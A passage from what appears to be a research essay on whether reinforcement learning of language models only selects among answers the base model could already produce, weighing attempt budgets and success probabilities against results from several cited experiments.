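The number of attempts is therefore the weakest part of most of these designs. A model with a success probability of 10^-4 will fail a problem 128 times in a row almost 99% of the time, and so will a model with a success probability of 10^-40. But in a training run that samples 768 answers per step, the first model will produce a correct answer about every 13 steps, while the second never will. This difference alone can make training succeed in one experiment and fail in another, even though both reported zero successes beforehand. The log of a failed RL run is often a better source of evidence than a separate test, since 100 steps at 768 answers each provide 76,800 attempts.

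### Which selection accounts fit the results

Suppose a defender of selection among whole answers claims that RL makes a problem solvable only if the base model can solve it within 1,024 attempts, a limit fixed in advance. OMEGA's limited gains on combinations are consistent with this claim. So are the failures of the two Qwen models in Qu's study, of Shin and colleagues' model without its warm-up, and of pass/fail training on Manufactoria. The claim also fits Qu's models that had seen enough mixed chains to solve some test problems before RL.

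Explaining Gemma's improvement by selection requires allowing more attempts. At a success rate of 5 × 10^-5, Gemma would need about 20,000 attempts on average to get one correct answer. That is still feasible, so a defender of the selection account who had set a limit of 100,000 attempts beforehand would have been right. Manufactoria may be a similar case, but 128 attempts per puzzle are too few to tell.

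In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, the model's Level 3 answers were common enough for RL to have selected them, but RL also improved the model's performance on combinations of functions that it had never rewarded. If this was also selection, RL must have selected something more general than individual answers, either a way of working, such as evaluating nested functions from the inside out, or a kind of step that many answers share. The same applies to the bouncing-ball programs.

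The shortcuts in the artificial grammar are the hardest case for a selection account, because treating single moves as the unit may not be enough to save it. No pretraining example contained a shortcut, so the pretrained model may have given each one a very low probability even in the right context. If the account holds that fine-tuning selects among steps the base model already takes at least 5% of the time, the shortcuts probably refute it. A defender could choose a still smaller unit, such as the single tokens that make up a shortcut, but almost any change looks like selection if the units are small enough.

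Abdulsalam and colleagues' model is small enough that calculation could settle much of this. Software could compute the pretrained model's probability for each shortcut at the point where the trained model uses it, which would directly test the account of selection among steps. It could also list valid solutions to the problems at difficulties 4 and 5 that fit within 256 tokens and add up their probabilities. If the total for a problem came to 10^-7, ten million attempts would probably include a solution, so selection among whole answers would remain possible with that budget. If nearly all the valid solutions together had a probability of 10^-40, selection among whole answers would not be possible with any feasible budget.
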